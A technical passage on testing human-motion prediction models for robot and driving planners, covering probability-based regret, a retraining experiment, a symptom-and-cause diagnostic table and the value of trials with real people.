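Rewards from different scenes aren't always comparable. In one simulated scene, the robot car wrongly predicted that a stopped truck would pull away, and it collided. In another, it swerved aggressively to avoid traffic at a junction. The regrets were nearly the same, 11.4 and 11.7, although the collision was the worse mistake. Nakamura and colleagues therefore convert rewards into probabilities, giving each plan a probability proportional to $e^{R_R}$. Regret becomes the probability of the best plan minus that of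 the chosen one. On this scale, the collision scored 0.56 and the swerve 0.34. The same method works for planners that generate likely actions without a reward function.

The probabilities depend on which alternative plans engineers include in the list. If the list contains only the best plan, with a reward of 0, and the chosen plan, with a reward of −2, the regret is 0.76. If it contains ten versions of the best plan, they share the probability and the regret falls to 0.09, although the robot's mistake is the same. Scores are therefore comparable only if engineers build the list in the same way for every scene.

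Nakamura and colleagues applied the measure to 96 simulated drives. Only seven of the 20 drives with the highest regret were also among the 20 with the largest distance errors. One drive had a large distance error mainly because the model kept predicting that a faraway vehicle would change lanes.

They then retrained the human model on different sets of drives and measured the cost of collisions in held-out drives with high regret.

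| Drives used for retraining | Collision cost |
|---|---|
| None | 10.8 |
| 20 with the lowest regret | 7.5 |
| 20 at random | 7.2 |
| 20 with the highest regret | 3.8 |
| All 76 available | 1.2 |

Training on the high-regret drives cut the collision cost by 65%, much more than training on the same number of randomly chosen drives. Using all the data worked better, so the method is most useful when training on everything is impractical. The test set contained only three high-regret drives, which makes the exact percentages unreliable. Better prediction accuracy correlated with better driving only in the high-regret scenes. Engineers who can run only open-loop tests could therefore report accuracy on such scenes separately.

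Regret can miss a robot's mistake when the person would have responded to a different plan, because the formula changes the robot's actions but keeps the person's fixed. Suppose the robot waits to merge and the driver in the next lane holds speed. A merge would appear to cause a crash if the driver's recorded motion stayed the same, so waiting has zero regret. But the driver might have braked to let the robot in if it had merged. Regret therefore can't reliably detect a robot that keeps waiting, as in Swamy and colleagues' merge experiment.

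### From symptoms to causes

The table links common test results to their likely causes, based on the mechanisms and experiments described so far. Nobody has tested the table as a whole as a diagnostic guide, and a failing system may have several of these problems at once.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check or remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are low on familiar recordings but high on a new dataset | The model depends on features of its training data | Train on more varied recordings |
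| Errors rise in the same scenes when the planner takes over from a recorded human | The planner creates unfamiliar situations or changes how people behave | Collect data with the current planner |
| Errors are small at first but grow quickly over the horizon | Compounding error | Train the model on its own rollouts, or shorten the horizon |
| Chosen plans earn less than predicted, but randomly selected plans don't | Model exploitation | Penalise plans on which an ensemble disagrees |
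| Collisions continue with perfect forecasts of replayed traffic | The planner, or traffic that can't react | Inspect each collision, then test with reactive traffic |
| The robot does well only when the simulator waits for it | The model or planner is too slow | Test in real time on the robot's own hardware |
| The robot waits a lot, has few collisions and shows low regret | It underestimates how much people will yield | Try small signals that it can withdraw |
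| Simulated people leave the road or hit one another more than usual | The planner has taken them outside their training data | Repeat the test with another simulator |
| Two planners change places when the simulated people change | At least one planner suits a particular kind of simulated person | Compare both simulators with recordings of people near the robot |
| Predictions get worse over weeks of use | People are adapting to the robot | Repeat one standard manoeuvre and track the responses |

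The fourth row requires some plans that the planner wouldn't choose. In a simulator, engineers can run a random sample of them from the same starting points and compare the predicted rewards with the actual ones. If the model overestimates the rewards of all plans equally, it has a general bias, but if it does so mainly for the chosen plans, the search is selecting plans whose rewards the model overestimates.

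### Questions that need real people

If a robot does well with several different simulated people, its success probably doesn't depend on the quirks of any one of them. But the simulated people, like the networks in an ensemble, can all be wrong in the same way, for example if they were all trained on recordings in which nobody met a robot. Tran and colleagues consider real-world tests the most effective way to measure the effect of interaction, but used a simulator because such tests are expensive.

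Only trials with people can establish how they respond to a robot manoeuvre that is missing from every recording. Engineers also need these trials to find out whether people understand the robot's signals, how much effort or discomfort the robot causes them, and how their behaviour changes after weeks of contact. Nakamura and colleagues included a real pedestrian in one demonstration. Regret was 0.307 when a wrong prediction brought the robot too close, and below 0.08 when the prediction was right or the error didn't matter. These results are encouraging, but they come from only three encounters.

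A trial is more informative if engineers write down the human model's predictions beforehand. They can do this for several versions of a manoeuvre, from gentle to assertive. Within safe limits, they can then pick the version at random for each encounter, which avoids the confounding in traffic logs. To compare two robots, they can use a blind test in random order, as in the table-tennis study. Some participants should come back over several weeks, because a single session can't show how people adapt.

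Such trials can't measure the rate of rare accidents. By the same calculation that gave 299 missions for a 1% failure rate, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 would require about 30,000 encounters without a failure. Researchers can learn more from a trial of realistic size by measuring how hard people brake, how much room they leave and how soon they react, because every encounter provides this data even if nothing goes wrong.
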